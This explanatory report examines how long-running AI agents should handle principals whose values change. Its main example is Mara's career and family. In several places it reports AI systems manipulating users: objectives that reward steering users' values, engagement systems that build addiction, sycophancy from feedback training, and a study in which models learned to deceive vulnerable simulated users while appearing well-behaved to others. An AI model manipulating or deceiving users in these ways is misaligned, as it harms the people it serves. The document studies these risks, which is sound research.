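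An objective like this has an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues define this to mean that, under every best policy, the user's values develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing. The agent doesn't have to aim at the change. For example, an agent rewarded in training only for saving Mara money might turn down so many trips that she stops caring about travel.

Changing the figures so that Bob scores the first showing at −10,000, as he might if he really hated the idea, would protect him only until the horizon reached 113 steps. The believer could also raise his own scores in reply, and the original Bob could then increase his penalty again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no point at which it would stop.

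Adding up scores from different selves can even favour a plan that every self rejects. Suppose someone's original self scores each step at 5 if the agent leaves her alone and 0 if it pushes her, while her changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves always prefer no push. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone totals 50, while nine pushes followed by a rest total 185, because the changed self uses bigger numbers. Tripling the later Mara's scores put the house ahead of C for the same reason.

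The arithmetic also can't show whether a change is a good one. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with the energised Diana and with the original Bob, but an objective based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. Any basis for separating them, such as how the change came about, has to come from outside the model.

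### How far ahead the agent plans

A short horizon seems like an easy remedy, since Bob was safe at two steps. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time for the gains from a change to outweigh the reward lost in making it. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which the agent can change the user once, irreversibly, and nothing happens by chance. They prove that if the user's average reward after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. This is because the agent loses reward only once, when it makes the change, and gains reward at every step afterwards.

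But no single horizon is safe against every kind of influence, because some kinds are rewarded immediately and others only after many steps. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon, though, may let a recommender system learn to build an addictive habit, which takes many steps. In another constructed case, the agent loses 10 points in each of the first two steps of influence and then gets 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the user alone gets it 1 point per step. Influence is then the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

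A system may also optimise for longer-term effects than its designers realise. In 2016 YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. Such a system chooses one video at a time, but its prediction includes the effect of that choice on later viewing. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate and the company keeps retraining the system on new data, it ends up with the same policy that long-term planning would produce.

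### Serving the original ambition

Another remedy is to score everything by the values the user had at the start, so that the agent seems to have nothing to gain by changing them. This works for Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if the developer first records his values after a friend has made him a believer, the result is lock-in, because the best policy is then to keep showing him theories and to win him back if he loses interest. Recording his values again every year might not help, because the agent will have kept him a believer and he will ask for more theories.

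Scoring an agent by a person's starting values doesn't even ensure that the agent leaves those values alone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that goes by his original ambition gets him writing and keeps him at it, although by his new values each step scores −10, for a total of −1,000 after 100 steps. The assistant gets no reward for making Derek hate poetry, but he comes to hate it as a result of becoming the poet he wanted to be.

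Someone who takes ideals seriously might say that Derek got what he asked for, since he had accepted that he might be unhappy. But he has no way to call the assistant off, because its objective gives no weight to what he says once he has changed.

An agent can exert this kind of influence without speaking. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game, in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task she does most. At first she likes only delivering plates of soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loved carrying onions could do her favorite task more often. If training scores her robot partner by her enjoyment at each moment, the robot gets more reward by blocking the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. If training scores it by her starting values, it gets more reward by keeping her away from the onions, because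 she might come to enjoy carrying them.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. In the table, *R*(θ, *t*) is the reward that a person with values θ gives to step *t*. The user's values are θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₙ at the end. Σ means the sum over all steps. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected result.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Why it appeals | How it can fail |
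|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *R*(θₜ, *t*) | The self who lives through a moment judges it | It can reward turning the user into someone easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final | Σ *R*(θₙ, *t*) | People often judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections have no weight, so changing Bob pays even at a horizon of one step |
| Initial | Σ *R*(θ₀, *t*) | The agent seems to gain nothing by changing the user | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
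| Natural-shift | Σ of *R*(θ, *t*) averaged over the values θ the user would probably have had at step *t* without the agent | Values can develop as they would have anyway | The agent can't help the user improve on that development, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained | Σ *R*(θₜ, *t*), using only policies under which values develop just as they would without the agent | It rules out influence completely | Inaction is often the only policy left |
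| Myopic | *R*(θₜ, *t*) for the current step alone | The agent can't plan to profit from a change | Clickbait, and poor performance on long tasks |
| Privileged | Σ *R*(θ\*, *t*), where θ\* is a set of values the designer picks | It works if the designer picks well | Somebody has to decide which values are correct |
| Pareto | Any policy that every possible self scores at least as high as inaction, unless another such policy is better for one self and worse for none | No self does worse than it would have without the agent | Inaction is often the only policy left |

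Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the constrained objective and the Pareto rule. The Pareto rule permits influence only if no possible self would rather the agent had done nothing. In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the rule lets an AI system encourage either career. The rule extends Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, under which people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is good for them.

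### What these objectives would do to Mara

Suppose in month 2 Mara hasn't decided whether to try for a child, and the agent can sway her decision. If she stays childless, she keeps her earlier values and the agent signs the overseas contract. If she has a child, she will redirect the agent to the house near her family, and it will obey. The agent's reward in training depends only on which home she ends up with.

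By Mara's initial values, the contract scores 90 and the house 30, so the agent gains 60 points by steering her away from parenthood. This incentive exists partly because the agent will have to obey her if she redirects it in month 14, so it gains by making sure she never does. If it were free to ignore her, it could sign the contract whether or not she had a child, and would gain nothing by interfering with that decision. Letting Mara overrule the agent is still right, but it isn't enough if training keeps scoring the agent by her old values.

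Scoring the agent by Mara's final values reduces what it gains from steering her, but doesn't eliminate it. Mara would give the contract 90 if she stayed childless and the house 80 if she became a mother, so the agent still scores 10 more by steering her away from parenthood. This time, though, the two scores come from different selves, and tripling all the mother's scores would produce an equally valid scale. On that scale she gives the house 240, and the agent scores 150 more by talking Mara into having a child. Unless somebody has matched the two selves' scales, perhaps by Pettigrew's method, the choice of units determines whether the agent discourages parenthood or promotes it.

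The real-time objective gives the agent a similar reason, which grows stronger as the horizon lengthens. Suppose 90 and 80 are now monthly scores that start in month 14, and that discouraging remarks from month 2 to month 13 annoy Mara enough to lower the score by 5 points a month, or 60 in all. The agent recovers those points by the end of month 19 and is 410 points ahead over the full five years. A strictly myopic agent would never start making the remarks, but it also wouldn't spend her savings this month on a qualification that would benefit her in three years.

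The natural-shift objective protects Mara if she would certainly have had a child without the agent, because it then uses only the mother's scores, which are higher for the house. But if the chance was only 30%, the contract scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 and the house scores 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 45, so the agent again gains by steering her away from parenthood. The formula keeps those weights even after the child is born. The constrained objective forbids any steering, but it also forbids much of the agent's work. For example, the agent couldn't find Mara a job with generous parental leave, because that might make her more likely to have a child.

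In month 14, the Pareto rule gives a sensible answer. Letting both offers lapse (D) counts as inaction, and both selves score it at 40. The rule excludes the contract, which the later Mara scores at 20, and the house, which the earlier Mara scores at 30. Both selves prefer C to D, so the agent pays to keep the two offers open. Once C has run out, however, D is the only remaining option the rule allows. The agent must then let both homes go, although each self has an option it scores at 80 or more.

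Oddly, the agent could get around this by tossing a coin between the contract and the house, because the rule compares expected scores. The toss has an expected score of 60 for the earlier Mara and 50 for the later one, both above 40. Few people would want an agent to choose a family's country this way, especially when the later Mara can tell it which she wants.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the Pareto test, so in real situations the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Mara's case supports their objection. The rule also lets every self she could become veto an action, including a self that would exist only if the agent introduced her to a cult. Their own approach, which limits how far a system may move someone's preferences, avoids that veto, but somebody has to set the limits.

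### Which objectives current training resembles

Developers seldom choose among these objectives openly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences. Developers collect pairs of answers, record which one a person preferred, and use this data to build a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model, which serves as the environment for the rest of the training, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. Neither stage checks whether the same person would prefer the same answer a year later.

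Which objective this resembles depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, Carroll and colleagues consider the method close to the myopic objective, since it rewards one reply at a time. If a step is a word or part of a word, the method is closer to the final objective. The rater judges a reply after reading all of it, and by then flattery or a confident tone may have swayed the rater. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why such training can make models sycophantic. In practice, the reward model also blends ratings from many people in many moods, so the result is something like the privileged objective with a set of values that nobody chose.

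Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training is still mostly short-sighted. They find the same limitation in Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, because it generally deals with isolated outputs. They want training to draw on signals that cover days, months and years. An agent with a five-year task probably needs this, but if Carroll and colleagues are right, longer horizons will also make slower kinds of influence worth learning. Denton and colleagues report that when recommender platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept coming back, the change often failed to reduce problems such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. They accept that longer horizons require developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing.

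Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement pursue something like the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. So would a chatbot trained to maximise its total thumbs-ups over a conversation, with the user rating every reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can teach a model but not how often it happens with real people. The results also suggest that a company could test its agent on a thousand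 typical principals and miss the problem.

Other recent methods train agents towards a fixed target. *PEARL* (2026) trains an assistant to manage a calendar over many rounds and rewards it when its decision to accept or decline an event matches a preset correct answer. It assumes that the assistant's understanding of the user's preferences becomes more stable over time, so the reward shifts in later rounds towards applying that understanding consistently. This makes sense while an assistant is getting to know someone with settled habits. It would suit Mara badly, because her preferences change in month 14, when such an agent would have learned to rely on its record of her earlier ones.

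*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for people who act clumsily at first and improve, but it assumes that one true reward function measures their success throughout. When Mara turns from conferences to nurseries, an agent that assumes this might conclude that for 13 months she had been bad at pursuing what she wanted. Carroll and colleagues consider methods that infer goals from behaviour to be close to the initial objective, provided that the person's values don't change while the system is learning them.

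### What the model takes for granted

Several of the objectives compare the agent's policy with inaction, which is hard to define in a long delegation. D is what happens if the agent does nothing in month 14. Inaction could also mean that Mara never hired the agent, in which case she might still be in her old office job, living near her family. Her earlier self scored that job at 20, and her later self might score that life at 70. Against this baseline, the later Mara would reject both the contract and C, which she scores at 65. The house passes because the earlier Mara scores it at 30, above her baseline of 20, and the later Mara scores it at 80, above her baseline of 70. The Pareto rule therefore selects the house instead of C, although neither self's scores for the four options have changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is difficult to define, and say that designers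 should be more cautious about influence where it is especially difficult.

The reward functions also score what the agent does and what happens in the world, but not the change from one set of values to another. Mara might not mind coming to prefer home, as long as the agent hasn't nagged her into it. The model can't represent that wish directly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to do so.

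Another difficulty is that a state of mind mixes beliefs and moods with values. If Mara calls off a grant application because she now believes the field is crowded, her decision can look like a change in her reward function, just as it would if she had stopped caring about the work. Carroll and colleagues think that changes of belief generally shouldn't count as changes of reward, but doubt that developers can fully separate the two. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately from values, though a system would still have to infer both from the same behaviour.

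The largest assumption is that the agent knows every reward function its user could come to have and how each action would change the user. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict between selves remains even with perfect knowledge. A real developer would have to learn both from records of many people and assume that people in the same state of mind change in the same ways. Moss's objection about smaller groups applies here too. The agent would also have to infer Mara's current state of mind from only her messages, her bookings and the invitations she turns down.

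## Noticing that the principal has changed

Mara's agent works from a stored picture of her values rather than observing them directly, and that picture can be months out of date before she writes anything that plainly contradicts it.

### What the agent stores

A language model by itself carries nothing over between sessions. A program around it saves text about the user and later adds some of it to the model's input. For Mara, the saved text includes her instructions from month 1, her past conversations, and preferences the agent has inferred, such as "wants to keep costs down".

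*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes stored facts from stored preferences. An agent reasons from a fact but applies a preference as a standing instruction, so an outdated preference affects its actions more directly than an outdated fact does. A preference can also grow beyond what the user meant. In the survey's example, a preference for fast checkout gradually becomes permission to buy things without confirmation.

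Many memory systems search for passages that resemble the user's latest request. When Mara asks about housing, such a system finds what she said about overseas flats in month 3 and may miss the message announcing the birth, which doesn't mention housing. *TransMem* (2026) argues that the agent often needs the update that explains how one preference replaced another, rather than any single memory. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a system that stores each belief about the user with its evidence, scope and status. An entry for Mara might read: "Wants to live abroad. Based on her instruction in month 1. Applies to career decisions. Not confirmed since the birth." The last sentence gives the agent a reason to check before it signs a lease.

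### Missing a change and imagining one

Mara's agent could miss a real change, for example by treating the conferences she turns down after the birth as scheduling clashes.

The agent could also make the opposite mistake and treat a temporary mood as a change in values. In month 5, Mara loses a grant, catches flu and writes that she is sick of science and wishes she had stayed at home. The agent concludes that her values have changed and withdraws three applications. But she still wants to apply, and the following Thursday she asks how the applications are going.

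*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example. A student sends one panicky email saying he may not be cut out for the work, and another full of excitement about two research ideas. His personality is the same in both. To see how common such variation is, Harry and colleagues took three posts, each from a different forum, by each of 1,667 Reddit users, and used a language model to score each post on 26 traits, including values. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72% to 74% of the variation in scores.

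That figure probably overstates how much people vary. As *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out, it includes measurement noise, and the two scoring methods that Harry and colleagues used hardly agreed on individual traits, with an average correlation of 0.06. Still, someone posting in a forum about depression will sound different from the same person asking about savings, so a single message is weak evidence of a lasting change. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue, in the context of safety, that a user's mention of depressive thoughts in one session is harder to interpret than a trend over many sessions.

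*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that keeps a short-term average of a user's preferences and a slower, long-term one, and adapts when the two diverge. It tracks style preferences, such as tone and length. If an agent tracked Mara's values this way, a divergence would show that something had shifted, but the agent would still have to wait to find out whether the shift lasted.

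### A model of a stale picture

An out-of-date picture may also influence the person it describes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this. At each step, the stored picture *M* moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values *V*:

new *M* = (1 − λ) × *M* + λ × *V*

The user's values change too. They fluctuate slightly at random, drift towards those of the people around her, and adapt to her surroundings. The agent also pulls them towards the stored picture with strength α, because she relies on an assistant that keeps treating her as the person in its records. Without the random fluctuations and the influence of other people, the rule is:

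new *V* = *V* + α × (*M* − *V*) + *w* × (*E* − *V*)

Here *E* stands for the values that would suit her surroundings and *w* for how quickly she adapts to them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures the agent's influence on the user.

Suppose Mara's wish to live near her family is 30 out of 100, and the stored picture is also at 30. The birth moves *E* to 80. Let *w* be 0.5, α be 0.2 and λ be 0.1.

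| Step | Mara's values | Stored picture | Mara's values with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 55 | 30 | 55 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 65.25 | 35.5 | 73.75 |

In step 2, Mara's new circumstances add 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points and the agent takes away 0.2 × 25 = 5. If α were 0.5, the two would cancel out in step 2, and she would reach only 56.25 in step 3. If α stayed at 0.2 but the agent updated faster (λ = 0.5), its picture of her would reach 52.5 by step 3, and she would reach 67.25.

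If nothing else changes, Mara and the stored picture both reach 80 in the end, so the agent has only delayed her. But if her surroundings keep changing at a steady rate, she never catches up, and her lag is 1 + α/λ times what it would be without the agent. When λ is 0.1, the agent doubles her lag if α is 0.1 and makes it six times as large if α is 0.5. The gap between Mara and the stored picture depends on λ but not α, so a company couldn't detect this effect by checking how closely its agents' pictures match their users.

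Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users, each with their own agent and with values on 60 dimensions. When the surroundings changed steadily, users with stronger anchoring (a higher α) ended up with values less suited to those surroundings. They also recovered more slowly after a sudden change. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, and faster updating removed much of the delay. In one run with an extreme change, users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their agents heavily. In this model, people use an agent less when its picture of their values stops being accurate, so users whom the agent holds close to an old picture have little reason to leave. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

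The simulation shows what would happen if people and agents followed these rules. It can't show how strongly Mara's agent influences her, because Tomašev and colleagues chose the values of α rather than measuring them in real users. It also assumes that adapting to one's surroundings is good, though the researchers acknowledge that some changes are harmful and that an anchor in the past might then protect people. If Mara's new surroundings were a group that cut her off from her friends, for example, a slow agent might help her.

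The recovery runs also include only small random fluctuations and no bad weeks, so they barely test the risk of updating too fast. Suppose the picture is at 30, the agent updates it weekly, and Mara behaves for one week like someone at 80. The picture moves to 35 with λ at 0.1, but to 55 with λ at 0.5. If she really has changed, four weeks of updates bring it to about 47 at the lower rate and about 77 at the higher one. No single rate avoids both overreacting to a bad week and responding too slowly to a real change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest updating faster and reducing the agent's influence while the user is adapting, but a real agent can't observe *E* and would need some other sign of adaptation.

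### Tests of preference tracking

Researchers have tested whether language models keep up with users whose preferences change. *P-ContextBench* (2026) reports that a 2025 test found leading models struggled with these changes even when the conversations made them explicit. Later tests help explain why.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. In cases like the cyclist's, it recognised the change 69% of the time when asked directly, for example, whether he still cycles to work. It took the change into account in 55% of requests such as planning the week's commute. But when a request assumed the old situation, such as a maintenance plan "since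 the user rides a bike every day", it objected only 14% of the time. People make such requests out of habit, so if Mara asks in month 15 what to pack "for the move", her agent shouldn't count that as a fresh decision to go.

Storing the new information isn't enough. One memory system retrieved it for 77.5% of direct questions and questions that assumed the old situation, yet still failed on 99% of the second type. Each time a new remark arrives, Chao and colleagues' own prototype determines which older entries are no longer valid. This raised a small older model's score from 8.7% to 68%, but the prototype still accounted for the change in fewer than half of the ordinary requests.

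*STALE* deals largely with facts and routines. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at preferences. It uses six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic philosophical discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model then has to pick which of five replies she would now like best. When a user's preference has changed, one of the five often reflects the old preference.

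The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than random guessing. Scores were low partly because Li, Paranjape and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points, so change accounts for a small part of the difficulty.

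A follow-up tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models often failed to infer the change from the evidence they were given.

People found that conclusion easier to draw. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, a majority chose the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. This shows that people share expectations about how a new job or a bereavement changes what someone wants, but a particular person may not fit them. An agent that inferred from the birth alone that Mara wanted to move home would do well on a test like this but would be wrong about any mother who still wanted to go abroad.

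*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences about how an agent should behave, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. Four simulated users each went through 99 sessions covering four months, during which five of their preferences changed. To score on a changed preference, an agent had to get it right both before and after the change. Agents with no memory did this 11.2% of the time, and agents that kept a running file of notes did it 25.4% of the time. Three systems that searched past conversations scored between 10.8% and 15%. When the researchers told the agents the current preference, the agents scored 98.3%.

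The agents that kept notes also carried preferences from work into personal life, and vice versa. If Mara tells her agent to stop asking before it declines work meetings, it may start declining her family's invitations without asking too. *Always-On Agents* identifies a related gap in the tests, which reward agents for following a stored preference but never for correctly ceasing to apply one.

### What long-term studies of users find

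These tests use simulated people whose preferences change on known dates. To make the changes realistic, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a two-point threshold, the figure was 45.7%.

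How often people change depends heavily on what counts as a change. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and most worked in data annotation or AI training. Two weeks is also too short to tell a lasting change from a passing one, and a planned outing is a much smaller event than a birth.

Some preferences last for years. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. These preferences were about chatbots, not about where to live, but they show that an old entry isn't necessarily wrong.

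The record can change in ways that look like a change in the person. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and volunteered more about themselves. If Mara mentions loneliness more often in month 14 than in month 2, she may be lonelier or just more willing to say so. Using an agent can also create a preference for it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, although they made that choice immediately afterwards.

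The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks, and evidence over longer periods is scarce. Participants who know that researchers are recording them may also behave differently than they would at home.

### What should count as evidence

An explicit statement is the best evidence that the principal has changed, and the tests suggest that agents use such statements much better than they use hints. But a statement can also reflect a passing mood. If Mara writes at three in the morning that she never wants to see another laboratory and asks the agent to cancel the next day's visit, the agent can cancel it without concluding that her career goals have changed. Her statement is stronger evidence if she repeats it a week later or explains what has changed.

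A life event is a reason to check whether the principal's preferences have changed, but not proof that they have. Most of the experiences in the 13-week study left people's preferences roughly unchanged. A birth is more likely to affect them, but the agent can't tell from the birth alone which of Mara's preferences it has affected.

A run of corrections can be strong evidence that Mara's values have changed, even if she never mentions them. Suppose the agent starts with a 5% chance that its picture of her values is out of date. She would correct 10% of its choices if the picture were right and 60% if it were out of date. One correction raises the chance to 24%, and three in a row raise it to 92%. The 92% figure assumes that the corrections are independent. If all three come while she has flu, they may have a single cause and together count for little more than one. Corrections spread over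 several weeks and different kinds of decision are much stronger evidence.

People also drop preferences without correcting anyone. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes instructions for generating test conversations in which simulated users show a dropped preference through reduced interest as well as open rejection, with the signs scattered across the history. Mara, for example, might take longer to open each list of vacancies and ask fewer questions about it.

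Silence is the hardest to interpret. If Mara reads the agent's weekly summary and has often objected to things in it, a week without objections is some evidence that she agrees. If she hasn't opened a summary since the birth, the agent can't infer anything about her values from her silence. Continued use isn't much better evidence, since in Tomašev and colleagues' model people go on relying on an agent that is holding them back.

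### Questions that create their own answers

Asking Mara what she wants, instead of inferring it, can influence her answer. In *Humans are not agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a man who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, yet every year wants to live until the next. Someone who manages his diary must book him a meeting with one of two philosophers. One will persuade him to follow his long-term preference, and the other his short-term one. He will accept the advice of whichever philosopher he meets first and never change his mind again.

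The scheduler wants to do what the man prefers, but the man won't have a settled view about which of his preferences should take priority until after the meeting. If the scheduler books the first philosopher, the man's considered preference will be to die after a century, and if the scheduler books the second, it will be to live forever. Armstrong argues that an AI system that helps people while learning what they want will often be in the scheduler's position.

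Mara's agent could do something similar with a single message. It might ask, "You've worked towards this post for years. Do you still want it?" or "Would you like your child to grow up near their grandmother?" A tired new parent could sincerely say yes to either. If the agent asks only one and saves the reply as her confirmed preference, it has helped to create that preference. Even a quick check such as "You wanted some distance from your family. Is that still true?" starts from the old value and makes agreement the easiest reply. *PRISM-X* asked its participants in much the same way, which may have raised the 92% figure.

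Armstrong's example is extreme because the man, unlike Mara, can't skip the meeting or reconsider afterwards. The agent can describe the two homes in one message, let her answer in her own words, and save its question with her reply so that later readers can see what she was answering. It can also ask again on another day with the homes in the opposite order. If her answer changes with the order, she probably hasn't made up her mind, and the agent should record that instead of choosing whichever answer fits what it already believes about her.

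## Acting while it is unclear whose values govern

Suppose Mara has given the agent two different answers about which home she wants, and one of the offers expires in nine days. Signing would fit only one of her answers, and waiting too long would fit neither. The agent needs to act in a way it could defend to Mara whether she held the values behind her first answer or her second.

### Small steps and a way back

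The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit considered a version of this problem before Paul did (Oxford University Press, 2021). In *Big Decisions* (2006), she suggested that decision theory works only for ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but fails for subatomic particles and in outer space. In *Opting*, an earlier summary of the idea, she used "opting" for a big private decision that transforms the person who makes it. She contrasted it with converting and with drifting, in which people end up in a new life without having decided on it.

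Someone who is opting can't calculate the best choice, because the choice will change the values she would use to judge it. Ullmann-Margalit thought a person in this position could still act reasonably by taking smaller steps and keeping the option to turn back. Mara's agent could follow this advice by arranging a six-week visit to the laboratory, then a year's secondment, and only then a permanent post.

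Small steps add up, however. Suppose Mara forbids any step that would cost more than £1,500 to undo. Over a year the agent takes ten steps that would each cost £1,200 to undo, such as giving up a tenancy and paying for a language course. Going home would now cost her £12,000, although the agent has never broken her rule. The limit should therefore also cover the total. The agent can track what it would cost Mara to abandon the plan, and ask her before taking any step that would raise that cost above an agreed amount.

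Small steps can also add up to a transformation, as Carel and Kidd observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love, where decades together can transform someone even though no single coffee or dinner does. Mara might move from a monthly video call with the laboratory to a weekend visit and then a short let, and come to belong there without ever deciding to. She would have taken small steps to avoid opting, and drifted instead. She may be delighted with the result, but the agent chose the steps. Every few months it should tell her where they are leading ("at this rate you'll be living abroad by spring"), because her approval of the next step is little evidence that she wants the end result.

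The option to reverse a decision can fail in a similar way. If Mara can leave a year's secondment with one month's notice, the arrangement is reversible. But after ten months she may no longer want to leave, and her old job may have been filled. The agent should check from time to time that she can still go back, but it can't restore the values she had when she started.

Some decisions, such as having a child, can't be tried on a small scale first. Mara would also learn little about winters there with a baby from a six-week summer visit without one. In such cases the agent can slow down and collect other parents' accounts, but it shouldn't assume that a small trial has answered the question.

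### What a way back is worth

Suppose in month 1 the laboratory offers Mara a place on fixed terms, or on terms that let her withdraw later for a fee worth 5 points. The agent estimates a 30% chance that she will have a child and that her values will change as they did in the original example. If that happens and her terms allow it, she will withdraw and move to the house near her family.

| Booking | No change (70%) | Change (30%) | Expected score |
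|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by the values she will then hold | 90 | 20 | 69 |
| Changeable, by the values she will then hold | 85 | 75 | 82 |
| Fixed, by her original values | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Changeable, by her original values | 85 | 25 | 67 |

The fixed booking scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 by the values she will then hold. The changeable one scores 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 = 82, because the fee takes 5 points off whichever home she ends up in. Without a fee it would score 87, so the fee is worth paying if it takes off up to 18 points. In general, that limit is 60 points times the chance that her values will change. A 5-point fee is worth paying if that chance is just over 8% or higher.

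The 82 combines scores from the earlier and later Mara, so it depends on how their scales compare. But the changeable booking still scores higher unless one of the later Mara's points is worth less than about a fifth of one of the earlier Mara's.

By her original values, the fixed booking wins by 90 to 67. This assumes that her month 1 scores, including the 90 for the overseas contract, would be the same with or without a child. If she already thought that living abroad with a baby would score only 10, the fixed booking would fall to 66 and the changeable one would narrowly win. But then the birth would be a change of circumstances that she had allowed for, and her earlier and later values would not conflict.

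Flexibility leaves the earlier Mara 23 points worse off, and the fee accounts for only 5 of them. The other 18 come from the 30% chance that her later self will use the clause and move home, so even a free clause would make her worse off by her original values. A person can normally ignore an extra option that she doesn't want, but the earlier Mara can't ignore this one, because someone with different values will hold it.

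The same clause would also help the earlier Mara if she were worried only about bad news. Suppose her values are certain to stay the same, but there is a 30% chance that the laboratory will lose its funding. If it does, the contract would be worth 10 to her and a post at another laboratory 70. The fixed booking scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66, and the changeable one scores 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 65 = 79.

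Keeping Mara's options open therefore favors her later self if her values change, because that self then makes the decision. It also protects both selves against new facts. If the agent gave weight *w* to her original values and the rest to her later values, it would buy the changeable booking only when *w* was below about 0.36. Option C in month 14 was less contentious because both selves preferred it to letting the offers lapse, so the Pareto rule allowed it.

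The agent has good reasons to favour the later self here, but it should be open about doing so. In month 1 it could tell Mara, "This clause lets you leave if you change your mind, even if you'd dislike that change now." She may decide she wants the fixed terms, and she is entitled to take that risk.

### What flexibility costs

The agent could try to avoid serving the wrong self by asking Mara about every choice. If it makes 40 choices a week and each question takes her two minutes, she will spend 80 minutes a week answering more than 10,000 questions over five years. She would probably start approving things without reading them long before then.

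The agent could time its questions better by collecting minor ones into one monthly message and interrupting Mara only for steps she couldn't easily undo. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that the most efficient arrangement was to group tasks together, with human input at the start and end. Renee Gosline found that well-placed friction improved results with little loss of efficiency.

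Asking can also make her miss a deadline. Suppose the agent never signs without Mara's approval, and any offer she doesn't answer in time lapses, leaving her with a score of 40. If there is a 30% chance that her values have changed, signing without asking scores 69 by the values she now holds. Asking scores 87 if she always replies, and still scores higher than signing if she misses fewer than about 38% of deadlines. If the chance of a change is only 2%, signing scores 88.6 and asking scores at most 89.8, so asking is worse if she misses more than about 2% of deadlines. The agent should therefore ask much more readily after a birth or a bereavement than in an ordinary month.

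Postponing a decision repeatedly can lose more than it gains. If each three-month extension loses 5 points, four of them lose 20, which is more than the 18 that flexibility was worth in month 1. An extension also helps only if the agent learns something in that time. If Mara is too exhausted to think about the move for three months, the agent will reach the next deadline knowing no more than it does now.

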